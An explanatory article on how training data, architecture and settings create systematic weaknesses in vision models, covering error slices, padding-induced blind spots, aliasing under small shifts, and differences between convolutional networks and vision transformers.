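# How architecture and hyperparameter choices create systematic weaknesses in vision models

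## What is a systematic weakness in a vision model?

A vision model is a program, almost always a neural network, that takes an image as a grid of numbers and computes a description of what the image shows. An image classifier scores each category in a fixed list, such as 93 dog breeds, and outputs the category with the highest score. An object detector outputs a list of rectangles, each with a category and a confidence score. In a street scene, it might detect six pedestrians and a traffic light. Classifier errors are easy to count because each image has one right answer. Detector errors are counted by object, with separate counts for missed objects and false detections. *GH-ESD* (2025), which presents a method for grouping such errors, divides the first count by the number of objects present and the second by the number of detections the model made.

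Developers train a vision model on labelled images instead of writing rules for it. An optimization routine adjusts the network's internal weights (25.6 million in ResNet-50, a standard classifier) until the outputs mostly match the labels. A network can fit its training images well and still do badly on others, so developers split their labelled images into three sets before training. They use the training set to adjust the weights, the validation set to compare versions of the model, and the test set to estimate the accuracy of the version they choose. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026), from the Dutch research organization TNO, used 6,391 dog pictures for training, 762 for validation and 887 for testing. Its breed classifier got 88% of the validation images and 90% of the test images right. Both figures are held-out accuracies, meaning accuracies on images that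 come from the same source as the training images but weren't used for training.

### How developers choose a model

A vision model's architecture and hyperparameters are both chosen before training. The architecture consists of the network's layers, their sizes and how they connect. Hyperparameters are settings such as the learning rate (how far each correction moves the weights) and the strength of data augmentation (cropping, recoloring or otherwise altering training images to make the model less sensitive to such changes). *Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, uses "hyperparameter" more broadly, for "anything that we can control in order to affect learning", which would include the number of layers. Distinguishing the two is still useful because they can cause failures in different ways.

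There are far more combinations than anyone can try, so developers train some candidates and compare them. The survey by Franceschi, Donini and colleagues (2024), *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning*, writes the usual objective as an average over the validation set:

$$f(\lambda)=\frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{(x,y)\in V} L(h_\lambda(x),\,y)$$

Here λ stands for the chosen settings, h_λ for the network produced by training with those settings, V for the validation images x with their labels y, and L for the penalty on each answer, in the simplest case 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. Hyperparameter optimization is the automated search for the λ with the lowest f. It may draw settings at random, or fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to pick the next trial. Architecture search does the same for network layouts. Each trial means training a network, and in an example from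 Franceschi and colleagues, even training ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten classes, took more than two hours on a cloud machine. Both kinds of search usually score each candidate with a single number, which gives every image the same weight and doesn't show what kinds of images the errors fell on.

People who choose models by hand tend to do the same. *Model Selection's Disparate Impact in Real-World Deep Learning Applications* (Forde, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) describes a 2019 survey in which Srivastava and colleagues gave participants made-up results for three skin cancer models and asked which was fairest. Most picked the model with 94% overall accuracy, although it was 89% accurate for women and 99% for men. Another model was 91% accurate overall, with 90% for women and 92% for men.

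### Slices, and when a slice is a weakness

A slice is a subset of images that share a describable property, such as night scenes with pedestrians. For detectors it is often more practical to slice the objects. Gannamaneni, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions*, mark each sample with e = 1 if the model gets it wrong and e = 0 if it does not. The error rate of a slice S is then the plain average

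$$\bar e(S)=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i\in S} e_i$$

and a systematic weakness is a slice whose error rate exceeds the rate on the whole dataset by a clear margin, where the margin persists on fresh images. The field has no agreed margin. Gannamaneni and colleagues mostly used a cutoff of 1.5 times the overall error rate. Liu, Bhatia and Fetit (2026), in *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation*, compare images that have an attribute with images of the same class that lack it, which guards against blaming the attribute for a class that is simply hard.

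The images in a systematic weakness must share a property other than being misclassified. Otherwise, one could collect every misclassified image into a set with a 100% error rate and learn nothing from it. All models make some scattered errors, for example because an object is seen from an odd angle or an image has the wrong label. A developer can't use these errors to predict which image will fail next, but can do so after learning that the model often misclassifies cars photographed from the inside.

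It is hard to tell a systematic weakness from random errors by eye. In *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues tested how well a small ResNet trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs, picked out cars among 50,000 validation images. It made 155 mistakes, some of which were actually labelling errors, and scrolling through them reveals no obvious pattern. Their slice discovery program, which automatically searches for groups of images the model handles badly, found groups such as car interiors, vintage trucks and police vehicles. It also returned at least one group whose images had nothing visible in common.

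Fresh images are needed because a search through enough small slices will find some with high error rates by chance. Suppose a model has no weakness and is 95% accurate on every kind of image. If its errors are independent and the test set is cut into 1,000 slices of 20 images each, about 75 slices will contain three or more errors, at least triple the average rate. Testing on new images of the same kind will usually expose these flukes, provided the slice's error rate is compared with the overall error rate on new images, since the overall rate tends to change too. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that accuracy dropped significantly across the board on new ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets built by closely following the original procedures, though the ranking of the models hardly changed.

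Which errors one counts also matters. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) examined a classifier for enlarged hearts and found that its accuracy ranged from 0.61 to 0.92 across subgroups. Part of that spread may arise because the share of patients with the condition varied from 8% to 61%. Sensitivity, the fraction of true cases the model catches, does not depend on that share, and it ranged from 0.10 to 0.98. In the worst subgroup the classifier missed nine in ten enlarged hearts, which would make it a poor screening tool for a hospital with many such patients.

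Gannamaneni and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector, on pedestrians who appeared large enough in street scenes to describe. Going by their figures, it missed about 6% of these pedestrians overall, and an estimated 22% in a slice containing 14% of them. Occlusion, skin color and clothing color recurred in the descriptions of its weak slices. Another model assigned the descriptions, so the 22% estimate includes a correction for labelling mistakes.

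### The arithmetic of averages

Suppose a model is 95% accurate overall but 40% accurate on a slice that holds 2% of the images. Overall accuracy is a weighted average of accuracy on the slice and accuracy on the rest, r, so 0.95 = 0.02 × 0.40 + 0.98 × r. That gives r = 0.942 / 0.98, or about 96.1%. If a developer raises accuracy on the slice to match the rest, overall accuracy rises by only about 1.1 points, to 96.1%, even though the model had been failing on 60% of the images in the slice.

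In a test set of 10,000 images, the slice has 200 images and accounts for 120 of the 500 errors. So 2% of the images produce 24% of the errors, which can't be seen from the overall accuracy of 95%. A search that ranks models by average validation accuracy would choose this model over one that is 94.9% accurate on every kind of image. Fixing a slice raises average accuracy by the slice's share of the images times its accuracy gap, so fixing a rare slice raises the average only slightly.

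A real model comes close to these invented numbers. Gannamaneni and colleagues gave a vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) 202,599 celebrity portraits and checked whether its top answer was "person". It was right 94.44% of the time overall but wrong on 69% of the 2,947 pictures of women wearing hats. Those pictures are 1.5% of the set and account for roughly 18% of the errors, yet raising the model's accuracy on them to match the rest would lift overall accuracy by only about 0.9 points. The model often answered "artifact", probably because of the hat. Its training labels contributed to the error, since they name the object a person wears or carries in some images and "person" in others.

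Overall accuracy can hide a weak class even when classes are balanced. Forde and colleagues point out that on CIFAR-10, where every class has the same number of images, a model could reach 94% accuracy with perfect accuracy on nine classes and 40% on the tenth. They call this case pathological and do not find it in practice, but milder versions are common.

### Data, architecture and training settings

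A weakness can come from the training data, the architecture or the training settings. People usually suspect the data, with good reason. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2019) found performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets of medical images. The weak subsets tended to be rare, badly labelled, visually subtle or correlated with a misleading cue.

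Researchers can produce such weaknesses on purpose. Eyuboglu and colleagues picked training portraits so that neckties and eyeglasses mostly occurred together, then trained a necktie classifier on them. It correctly rejected 99.1% of people without a tie overall, but only 51.9% of those who wore glasses. Liu and colleagues introduced three faults into chest X-ray data: a false association between medical devices and the absence of a collapsed lung, a shortage of side-view images among the positive cases of enlarged heart, and wrong labels on 30% of the positive cases in frontal view. They kept only the models in which the fault had caused an accuracy gap of at least 10%, so the experiment shows that bad data can cause a weakness, but not how often it does.

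The network's design matters as well. Hooker (2021), in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"*, disputes the belief that a model merely reflects its dataset and argues that some design choices are better than others. According to *Faces of Fairness* (2025), unfair outcomes in facial expression recognition often remain after developers have addressed the problems in the data. An architecture's geometry can cause errors, as in a traffic-light detector that misses small lights at certain positions in the frame. Training settings determine, among other things, how long the network trains and which errors the optimizer corrects first. Even the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the image order, can shift errors from one group to another.

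These sources interact, so a weakness often can't be attributed to data or design alone. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) treats the difficulty of a group of images as a property of the data and the model together, and finds that the extra difficulty a model adds varies with its architecture, number of parameters and training time. One network may learn a slice that is rare in the training set while another does not. To test whether design contributes, an experimenter can hold the training images fixed and change only the design. If the gap on the slice changes by more than it would between reruns of the same design, the design is part of the cause, even if the data also contributes. Finding a better setting may cost less than collecting more data.

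### Corruptions and attacks

Slices can also be defined by image quality. Common corruptions are ordinary degradations such as blur, noise, snow or low contrast. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test, ImageNet-C. It applies 15 types of corruption, each at five severities, to the ImageNet validation images, producing 75 degraded versions of the same test. Hendrycks and Dietterich asked developers not to train on these versions. Accuracy on clean images doesn't show how unevenly a model handles different corruptions. ResNet-50 made 57% as many errors as AlexNet, an older network, when the brightness changed, but 89% as many when the images were distorted to look as if seen through frosted glass.

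An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make the model err. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first found such changes by searching for those that most increased the network's error, and the same change often fooled a second network trained on other images. The change can be invisible. In the standard illustration, two pictures of a panda look identical, but the network gets only one of them right. Researchers limit how large the change can be. A common limit for ImageNet, which *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) also uses, is that no color value may change by more than 4 on a scale of 0 to 255.

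Hendrycks and Dietterich define corruption robustness as average accuracy over degradations that are chosen without regard to the model and weighted by how often they occur. They define adversarial robustness as worst-case accuracy against changes tailored to the model, within the budget. A weakness in fog does harm without anyone intending it, and the harm grows with the number of foggy days, whereas an adversarial weakness does harm when somebody has a motive and a way to alter the input. A network can have one weakness without the other. *Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?* (2019) cites proofs that a network may withstand random noise and remain open to attack. The two are not wholly separate, though, since Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one defense against attacks also made the model's predictions more stable under everyday changes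 to the image.

Many natural failures occur on clear images that no attacker has altered. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) used a language model to add a companion object, an attribute or a new background to image captions. They then generated pictures from the captions, such as a dragonfly perched on a porcelain teacup, and used a detector to confirm that the original object was still there. The accuracy of current classifiers, both convolutional networks and transformers, fell by about 45%. Each round of the procedure keeps the picture on which ResNet-50 performs worst, so the figure measures how hard a plausible test can get, and the failure rate on ordinary photographs could be much lower.

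## How can a network's layout make it miss objects in certain places?

A detector may find a traffic light at one height in the frame and miss the same light slightly higher up. Padding the edges of the image and shrinking it by skipping positions, two ordinary operations in vision networks, can cause such misses.

### Convolution, stride and padding

A convolutional network passes an image through layers of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 by 3. The network lays the filter over a patch of the input, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds up the nine products and a constant. The result is one cell of an output grid, the feature map. For an input x, weights w and constant b, the cell in row i and column j is

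$$y_{i,j}=b+\sum_{a=-1}^{1}\sum_{c=-1}^{1}w_{a,c}\,x_{i+a,\,j+c}$$

A convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position, so moving an object by one pixel should move the filter's response by one pixel and change nothing else. This property is called shift equivariance. A network is shift-invariant if its final label stays the same when the object moves. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) note in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* that researchers long assumed convolutional networks had this invariance.

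The stride is the number of pixels the filter moves between one sum and the next. At stride 2, the filter skips every second position, which halves the height and width of the map. This saves memory and computation and lets later filters cover more of the scene. Many ImageNet classifiers halve both dimensions five times, so a side of 224 pixels shrinks to 7.

A 3×3 filter centered on an edge pixel extends past the image. If the network skips those positions, every layer trims a pixel from each side, and a corner pixel enters only one of the filter's sums, while a pixel well inside the image enters nine. Padding surrounds the feature map with extra cells, usually zeros, so that the map keeps its size and the corner pixel enters four sums. But the zeros are not part of the scene and usually differ from the values next to them.

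### The traffic light that scored 7%

*Mind the Pad* (Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2020) investigated a publicly available traffic-light detector that would find a small but visible light with a high score in one frame of a driving sequence, then miss it completely in the next. The main difference between the frames was a small vertical shift as the car moved forward. The detector was an SSD built on a small convolutional network called MobileNet. An SSD scores a fixed grid of candidate positions in one pass.

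The fault began with uneven padding. A filter moving at stride 2 can stop before reaching the padding on one side of the map, so it covers zeros only on the opposite side. During training, the weights adjust to this imbalance and the filters become lopsided. In one early layer of the detector, the average filter had negative weights on the left and positive ones at the bottom.

To see what this did to the feature maps, Alsallakh and colleagues gave the detector an image of all zeros. The image had no features, so any pattern in the maps must come from the network. The first layer's average map was uniform, but the second layer's had a one-pixel border, with lower values on the left and higher values on the other three sides.

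A border appears because of the constant b. Suppose the first layer turns the blank image into 0.5 everywhere, and a filter in the second layer averages nine cells. In the interior it outputs 0.5. At an edge, three of the nine cells are zero padding, so it outputs 0.33, and in a corner it outputs 0.22. Each further layer spreads this difference inward. By the eighth layer, the detector's maps had pronounced lines. Similar lines ran through the maps of real road scenes but didn't match anything in those scenes.

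The detector looks for small objects using 512 of these maps, from its eleventh convolutional layer. At each of 45 × 80 positions, it computes a score for "traffic light" and one for "background". On the blank image, "background" correctly scored higher everywhere, but in a band near the top the lines raised its score further and lowered the score for "traffic light". A real light in that band was therefore harder to detect. In one road scene, a highly visible light there scored 7%, far below the detection cutoff. When Alsallakh and colleagues shifted the picture up or down, the score became high again.

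They then ran a position sweep. They made a series of images, each with one traffic light in a different position, and plotted the detector's score for each position. The scores fell sharply in exactly the band where the lines ran. A sweep like this takes little work because the tester already knows where the light is and needs no new labels. It shows where a detector is weak, but not how often real objects will appear there.

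Symmetric padding, which fills the extra cells with a mirror image of the pixels along the border, removed most of the problem. It keeps a uniform map uniform. The detector could find lights in the old blind spot, and its scores were fairly constant across the frame apart from a regular ripple caused by the grid of candidate positions. The right and bottom borders remained difficult because the input size still made the padding uneven.

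Alsallakh and colleagues also retrained the detector with symmetric padding, following the original training procedure. Average precision, which penalizes both missed objects and false detections, rose from 49.58% to 57% at the usual threshold for overlap between predicted and true boxes. It rose from 3.7% to 8.44% at a stricter threshold, but only from 80.24% to 83.20% at a very loose one. Much of the gain may therefore have come from better-placed boxes, since the lines had distorted those too. They report one figure per padding method at each threshold, so it is unclear how much the gain would vary between training runs.

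### When padding is even

Whether padding is even depends on simple arithmetic. Let h_in be the height of the map entering a layer, h_out the height of the map leaving it, s the stride, k the filter's height and p the number of padding rows on each side. With its padding, the input has h_in + 2p rows. A filter that stops at h_out positions covers s(h_out − 1) + k rows. The filter uses all the padding on both sides if the two numbers are equal, that is, if

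$$h_{in}=s\,(h_{out}-1)+k-2p$$

The same condition applies to the width. For example, padding of 1 extends a side of 224 pixels to 226, and a 3×3 filter with stride 2 fits along it at 112 positions. The formula requires an input of 2 × 111 + 3 − 2 = 223 pixels for that many positions, so 224 is one too many. The filter never reaches the last row of zeros, so the layer has padding at the top but effectively none at the bottom. A side of 225 pixels gives 113 positions, and 2 × 112 + 3 − 2 = 225, so the padding is even.

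The condition must hold at every layer that shrinks the map. It fails at all five such layers for an image side of 224 pixels, which shrinks to 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7, but holds at all five for a side of 225, which shrinks to 113, 57, 29, 15 and 8. ResNet and MobileNet classifiers therefore need sides that are one more than a multiple of 32, such as 193, 225 or 257. The fault depends on the combination of layout and image size, since 224 is a correct size for VGG, an older design that shrinks its maps with unpadded 2×2 windows. Researchers have used 224 since AlexNet, mainly to keep results comparable.

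Alsallakh and colleagues trained five ImageNet classifiers at both sizes. They made the larger images by adding one row and one column of constant pixels on randomly chosen sides, which gave the networks no new information. MobileNet's accuracy rose from 68.19% to 68.80%, and ResNets with 18, 34, 50 and 101 layers gained 0.34, 0.42, 0.36 and 0.30 points. Any one of these gains could be due to the random seed, but all five classifiers improved, and the ResNets' filters became visibly more symmetric. ImageNet accuracy is a weak test for this fault because most objects in ImageNet photographs are well away from the edges.

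Zero padding remains the default, partly because it can make training and inference up to 50% faster than the alternatives, which have drawbacks of their own. Circular padding, for example, continues each edge with pixels from the opposite edge, which creates a false seam unless the image is a full panorama. The problem with zero padding persists in new systems. *AdaSpot* (2026) describes a model that finds the exact moment of an event in a video and selects part of each frame for closer analysis. With zero padding, the model tended to select the center of the frame in tennis videos, and its performance dropped. With padding that repeats the border pixels, the bias did not appear in any experiment or with any random seed.

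### Filters that respond to the border

In *Padding Aware Neurons*, Garcia-Gasulla, Gimenez-Abalos and Martin-Torres (2023) looked for individual filters that had learned to detect padding. They compared each filter's outputs along the four borders with its outputs in the interior. Ordinary edge detectors also respond to the border, since a row of zeros looks like an edge. To rule these out, the researchers compared the border outputs with only the most extreme interior ones.

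About 2% of filters passed both tests: 81 in ResNet-50, 138 in MobileNetV3 and 58 in GoogLeNet. A slightly looser cutoff raises the ResNet-50 count to 193. When Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues replaced the zeros with mirrored pixels, the filters they examined no longer distinguished the border from the interior.

They then changed the padding for only the 81 filters in ResNet-50, without retraining, and measured how much probability the network assigned to each class across the ImageNet validation set. "Drum" lost 9% and "cheetah" gained 10%. Of the 1,000 classes, 210 moved by more than 5%, and nearly all the classes that gained were animals. Changing the padding for 81 randomly chosen filters affected only a few classes. So the network had been using the border to classify images, perhaps because photographers frame animals differently from drums.

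The effect on decisions was much smaller. Of the 5,000 images whose scores changed most, only 67 received a different label. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues tested only classifiers, so their results don't show what these filters do in a detector built on the same network. They warn that a single row of zeros inside an image could activate the filters, and suggest adding such rows to training images for safety-critical uses.

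### Position failures with other causes

Training data, and not just padding, can make a model do worse at certain positions. Photographers usually center their subject, and *Corner Cases* (2025) points out that classification datasets therefore have few objects near the edges. A network trained on these datasets may do worse near the edges whatever its layout.

Pooling, the step that condenses features from the whole image into one list of numbers, can also make a model miss objects. *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026) finds that CLIP models, which match images with text, overlook objects away from the center, and attributes this to pooling. In large vision-language models, which pass image features to a language model, position bias may arise outside the image-processing stage. *Beyond the Vision Encoder* (2025) tests this by placing a key picture at different positions in a larger image and masking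 400 regions one at a time. The same parts of the key picture mattered wherever it was, so the study rules out perception as the source of the bias.

Placing an object at many positions against several backgrounds can help separate these causes. A blind spot caused by padding should stay in the same part of the frame in every scene. *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?* (2025) describes such a test of Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt names. An image generator inserted a robot at random positions on the road, and the detector's misses clustered in different places in different scenes. Padding alone can't explain that pattern, so the object's surroundings probably matter.

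### Aliasing

Striding can also make a network's output depend on position, even far from the image's edges. Suppose a row of pixels has the values 0, 1, 0, 1 and the network keeps every second one. Starting from the first pixel gives 0, 0, and starting from the second gives 1, 1. The stripes become uniformly dark or uniformly bright, depending on a shift of one pixel. This effect is called aliasing, and it happens when detail too fine for the coarser grid turns into a false pattern.

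Max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small window, also has this problem. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) gives the example of the signal 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1. Pooling it in windows of two produces 0, 1, 0, 1, but shifting the signal by one pixel changes the output to 1, 1, 1, 1.

Later layers then receive different values, and the label can change if two classes had similar scores. After five halvings of the resolution, only a shift by a multiple of 32 pixels is sure to put an object back on the same grid positions in every layer. Zhang measured consistency, which is how often a network gives two shifted copies of an image the same label. A standard ResNet-50 scored 89.20% on ImageNet, so about one pair in nine received different labels.

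Estimates of how often a small shift changes a network's output vary widely with the network and the kind of shift. Chaman and Dokmanić cite a finding by Azulay and Weiss that a one-pixel shift can change a network's output with 30% probability. Shifman and Weiss (2024) found in *Lost in Translation* that a random one-pixel shift changed ResNet-50's predicted label 5.5% of the time.

A detector's response to an object can change when the object moves by a single pixel. Glitzner, Neudeck and Härtinger (2022), in *Shift Variance in Scene Text Detection*, trained a text detector on images of a single "×" at positions four pixels apart, then tested it by moving the symbol one pixel at a time. The detector's peak response varied between 0.4 and 1.0 in a pattern that repeated every four pixels. A shift-equivariant network would have had the same peak response at every position, including those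 missing from the training set.

They also tested the detector on real photographs, shifting them by up to 16 pixels either way. Its score at the best shift was 12.91 points higher than at the worst on one benchmark, and 21.69 points higher on another with smaller text. They had included randomly shifted images in the training for this test, so data augmentation had not removed the problem. In a video, such a detector could lose and regain the same sign from frame to frame. These failures are harder to describe as a slice than a fixed blind spot is, because no region of the frame is always bad.

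### Blurring and adaptive grids

The standard remedy for aliasing is to blur a signal before discarding part of it. Early networks did this by averaging neighboring values, but max pooling replaced averaging because it gave better accuracy. Zhang noticed that blurring can be combined with max pooling. Max pooling is equivalent to taking the maximum at every position and then keeping every second result, so a blur can go between the two steps. In the example above, the two outputs become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, which are closer together than before.

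A blur five pixels wide raised ResNet-50's consistency from 89.20% to 91.31%, while doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6 points. The blur also raised accuracy from 76.16% to 77.04%, which was unexpected because blurring removes information. The average error on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C fell from 60.6% to 58.1%. The widest blur added only about 12% to the running time of one small network. But too much blur destroys useful detail, and Zhang found that the stronger filters visibly degraded pictures in image generation.

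Blurring also can't remove the problem entirely. Most networks follow each filter with ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. Two blurred maps may be very similar without being identical, and ReLU then cuts them off at different places. Chaman and Dokmanić show that even a mathematically ideal blur leaves this difference.

Adaptive polyphase sampling addresses sensitivity to small shifts by changing which pixels the network keeps. When a layer halves a feature map's height and width, it can keep any of four interleaved grids of pixels. An ordinary network always keeps the grid in the same position. A one-pixel shift moves each grid's values onto another grid, so the ordinary network ends up with different values. Adaptive polyphase sampling instead adds up the squared values on each grid and keeps the grid with the largest total. Because the shift only changes which grid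 holds each set of values, the network keeps the same set as before.

On CIFAR-10, this raised ResNet-18's consistency from 90.88% to 100% and its accuracy from 91.96% to 93.97%. The consistency is built into the layout and does not depend on the training images. When Chaman and Dokmanić turned the test images upside down, the modified network's consistency stayed at 100%, while a network trained on shifted images fell from 97.84% consistency to 84.94%.

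The perfect score applies only to circular shifts, in which pixels that leave on one side reappear on the other. When a camera turns, new content enters the picture instead. With ordinary zero padding and shifted crops, the method reached 95.12%, compared with 90.81% for the standard network. The method also assumes shifts by whole pixels, which a moving camera rarely produces.

### Alias-free convolutional networks

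*Alias-Free Convnets* (Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry, 2023) also addresses shifts of a fraction of a pixel. It modifies ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network, so that no layer causes aliasing. The hardest part to fix was the activation function, the nonlinear step after a filter, which in most networks creates detail too fine for any grid. The paper replaces it with a quadratic polynomial, which can at most double the fineness of the detail, so the network can enlarge the map, apply the polynomial, remove the excess detail and shrink the map again without aliasing.

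The resulting alias-free network gave the same label after every circular shift tested, by whole or half pixels. For half-pixel shifts, the standard ConvNeXt gave the same label 92.03% of the time, and a version with adaptive sampling did so 93.23% of the time. When an attacker chose the worst half-pixel shift for each image, the standard network's accuracy fell from 82.12% to 73.65%, while the alias-free network's stayed at 81.04%.

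The alias-free network's ordinary accuracy was about one point lower than the standard network's, and it needed far more computation. Training took 418 hours instead of 84, and processing an image took 9.16 milliseconds instead of 1.39, though Michaeli and colleagues expect better-optimized code to narrow the gap. The guarantee also covers only circular shifts. When the researchers moved the crop within a larger image by up to 10 pixels, the alias-free network still did best, but it beat the standard one by only 2.9 points.

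### Why vision transformers are sensitive too

A vision transformer has few striding layers, but its first has a very large stride. This layer cuts the image into patches, often 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a list of numbers, which is equivalent to a convolution whose stride equals the patch width. Because the grid of patches is fixed, moving the image by one pixel puts a slightly different set of pixels in every patch.

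In *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Soselia and colleagues (2023) examined each part of the design to find what else breaks equivariance. Attention, the operation by which patches exchange information, preserves equivariance when every patch can attend to every other. Some designs restrict attention to fixed windows to save computation, and a shift then changes which patches share a window. The network also adds a code for each patch's position, so an object that moves to another patch gets a different code. *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant* (2023) identifies another cause, patch merging, which combines neighboring patches deeper in the network.

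Ding and colleagues shifted images at random by up to 15 pixels. A small standard transformer gave the same label 86.61% of the time and a larger one 85.60%, so size did not help. They report that the accuracy of Twins, a transformer with window attention, fell from 80.57% to 62.40% under shifts of a few pixels. This drop must reflect unfavorable shifts, since random ones lowered accuracy only to 79.90%. They adapted the adaptive-grid method to transformers and reached 100% consistency with no loss of accuracy, though again with circular padding and whole-pixel shifts.

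Michaeli and Soudry (2025), in *Alias-Free ViT*, extended the alias-free approach to transformers. They started from XCiT, whose attention compares channels (the separate features computed for each patch) rather than patches. To compare two channels, the network multiplies their values at each position and adds up the products over the whole image, so the result doesn't change when both channels shift together. They then removed aliasing from the other layers, including the first, which now shrinks the image in several smaller, filtered steps. They kept the usual activation function because a polynomial lowered accuracy, so consistency under shifts is close to 100%, but perfect consistency isn't guaranteed.

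The small version of the model lost only 0.2 points of accuracy. Under the worst half-pixel shift, it got 81.1% of images right, against 71.3% for the original. Training took 487 hours instead of 69. The table compares the four approaches on ImageNet, but its rows use different networks and kinds of shift, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| Remedy | Network | Shifts tested | Consistency | Accuracy |
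|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurring (Zhang) | ResNet-50 | Shifted crops | 89.20% → 91.31% | 76.16% → 77.04% |
| Adaptive grids (Chaman and Dokmanić) | ResNet-18 | Circular, whole pixels | 80.39% → 100% | 64.88% → 67.05% |
| Alias-free convolutional network (Michaeli and colleagues) | ConvNeXt | Circular, half pixels | 92.03% → 100% | 82.12% → 81.04% |
| Alias-Free ViT (Michaeli and Soudry) | XCiT-Small | Circular, half pixels | 89.8% → 99.4% | 82.0% → 81.8% |

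### Shifts from a real camera

Training on very large image collections may not remove the need for special layouts. Shifman and Weiss tested DINOv2 and OpenCLIP, two models trained on such collections. They imitated a slight turn of the camera by moving a crop one pixel within a larger picture, so that one line of pixels left the frame and another entered. They then used the model's embedding (the list of numbers that represents an image) to find the most similar image to each crop among 1,300 of the same class. For about 40% of test images, some one-pixel shift changed which image was most similar.

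This similarity test is strict because several of the 1,300 images may be almost equally similar. DINOv2's label changed for only about 6.5% of images. But many systems use the embedding directly, for example to search for similar pictures, and the larger figure is the relevant one for them. The alias-free convolutional network did much better on the similarity test, at roughly 10%, though its guarantee does not cover such shifts.

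Shifman and Weiss propose a fix that needs no retraining. A fixed rule scores every possible smaller crop of the image, and the network processes only the highest-scoring one. If the camera moves by a pixel, that crop is usually still in the picture and still scores highest. The rule doesn't need to locate the object, and even scores from a random filter work. With this method, one-pixel shifts changed which image DINOv2 ranked as most similar only about 5% of the time, while its accuracy fell from 84.11% to about 82.5%. The method fails when the selected crop leaves the frame or a higher-scoring one enters, which is more likely with larger movements.

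## Do convolutional networks and vision transformers fail on different inputs?

Convolutional networks and vision transformers combine information from an image in different ways, and researchers have argued since 2021 about whether this gives them different weaknesses. In their standard forms it does, though much of the difference comes from training and from components that either kind of network can use. They also share some weaknesses. For example, both can change their output when an object moves by a pixel.

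### Filters and attention

A 3×3 filter combines only neighboring cells, so a convolutional network needs many layers to relate distant parts of an image. After ten such layers at stride 1, each cell depends on a square of just 21 × 21 pixels, although striding widens the square faster. A vision transformer can relate any two patches in a single layer. It does so by attention, for which Paul and Chen (2021), in *Vision Transformers are Robust Learners*, give the formula

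$$\operatorname{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\operatorname{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

The network uses the numbers that represent each patch to compute three lists, called a query, a key and a value. These lists are the rows of Q, K and V. Multiplying one patch's query by every patch's key gives one score per patch. Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the number of entries in a key, keeps long lists from producing huge scores. Softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and the patch's output is the weighted average of all the values. For example, scores of 2, 0 and 0 become weights of about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11.

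A transformer's attention weights depend on the image, while a convolutional filter's weights stay the same after training. The design of a convolutional network builds in two useful assumptions, that neighboring pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. A transformer has to learn such regularities from examples, so it usually needs more training data or stronger data augmentation to reach the same accuracy.

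Patch size limits how well a transformer can handle small objects. A 224×224-pixel image gives 196 patches of 16×16 pixels, but only 49 of 32×32 pixels. In Paul and Chen's list of models, a large transformer with 16-pixel patches reached 85.15% accuracy on ImageNet, while its counterpart with 32-pixel patches reached 80.99%. A traffic light 10 pixels across fills at most 39% of a 16-pixel patch, and the first layer encodes the light and its surroundings together in a single vector. Higher input resolution spreads the light over more patches but requires more computation. Doubling the image's width and height quadruples the number of patches and multiplies the number of query-key scores by 16.

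The patch grid also matters for small text. *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary* (2026) describes attempts to reconstruct written words from the numbers that multimodal models compute for image patches. In models that process patches without a separate image encoder, such as Gemma 4, the success of reconstruction depended on how densely the grid sampled the letters.

### Texture, shape and fine detail

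A picture with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant can reveal whether a classifier relies on shape or texture. Convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely mostly on texture. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) included this test in a study of 326 classifiers. In a comparison of similar-sized models, convolutional networks decided by shape 29% of the time and transformers 32%, a difference that could be due to chance.

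Training had a much larger effect. Adversarial training, which uses images altered by an attack, raised the share of shape decisions from 29% to 72%. Models trained to match images with text reached 56%, compared with 35% for the same kinds of network trained on class labels. Models that rely on texture do worse when blur or an artist's style has removed it, but they may do better where shape carries little information, as in telling fabrics apart.

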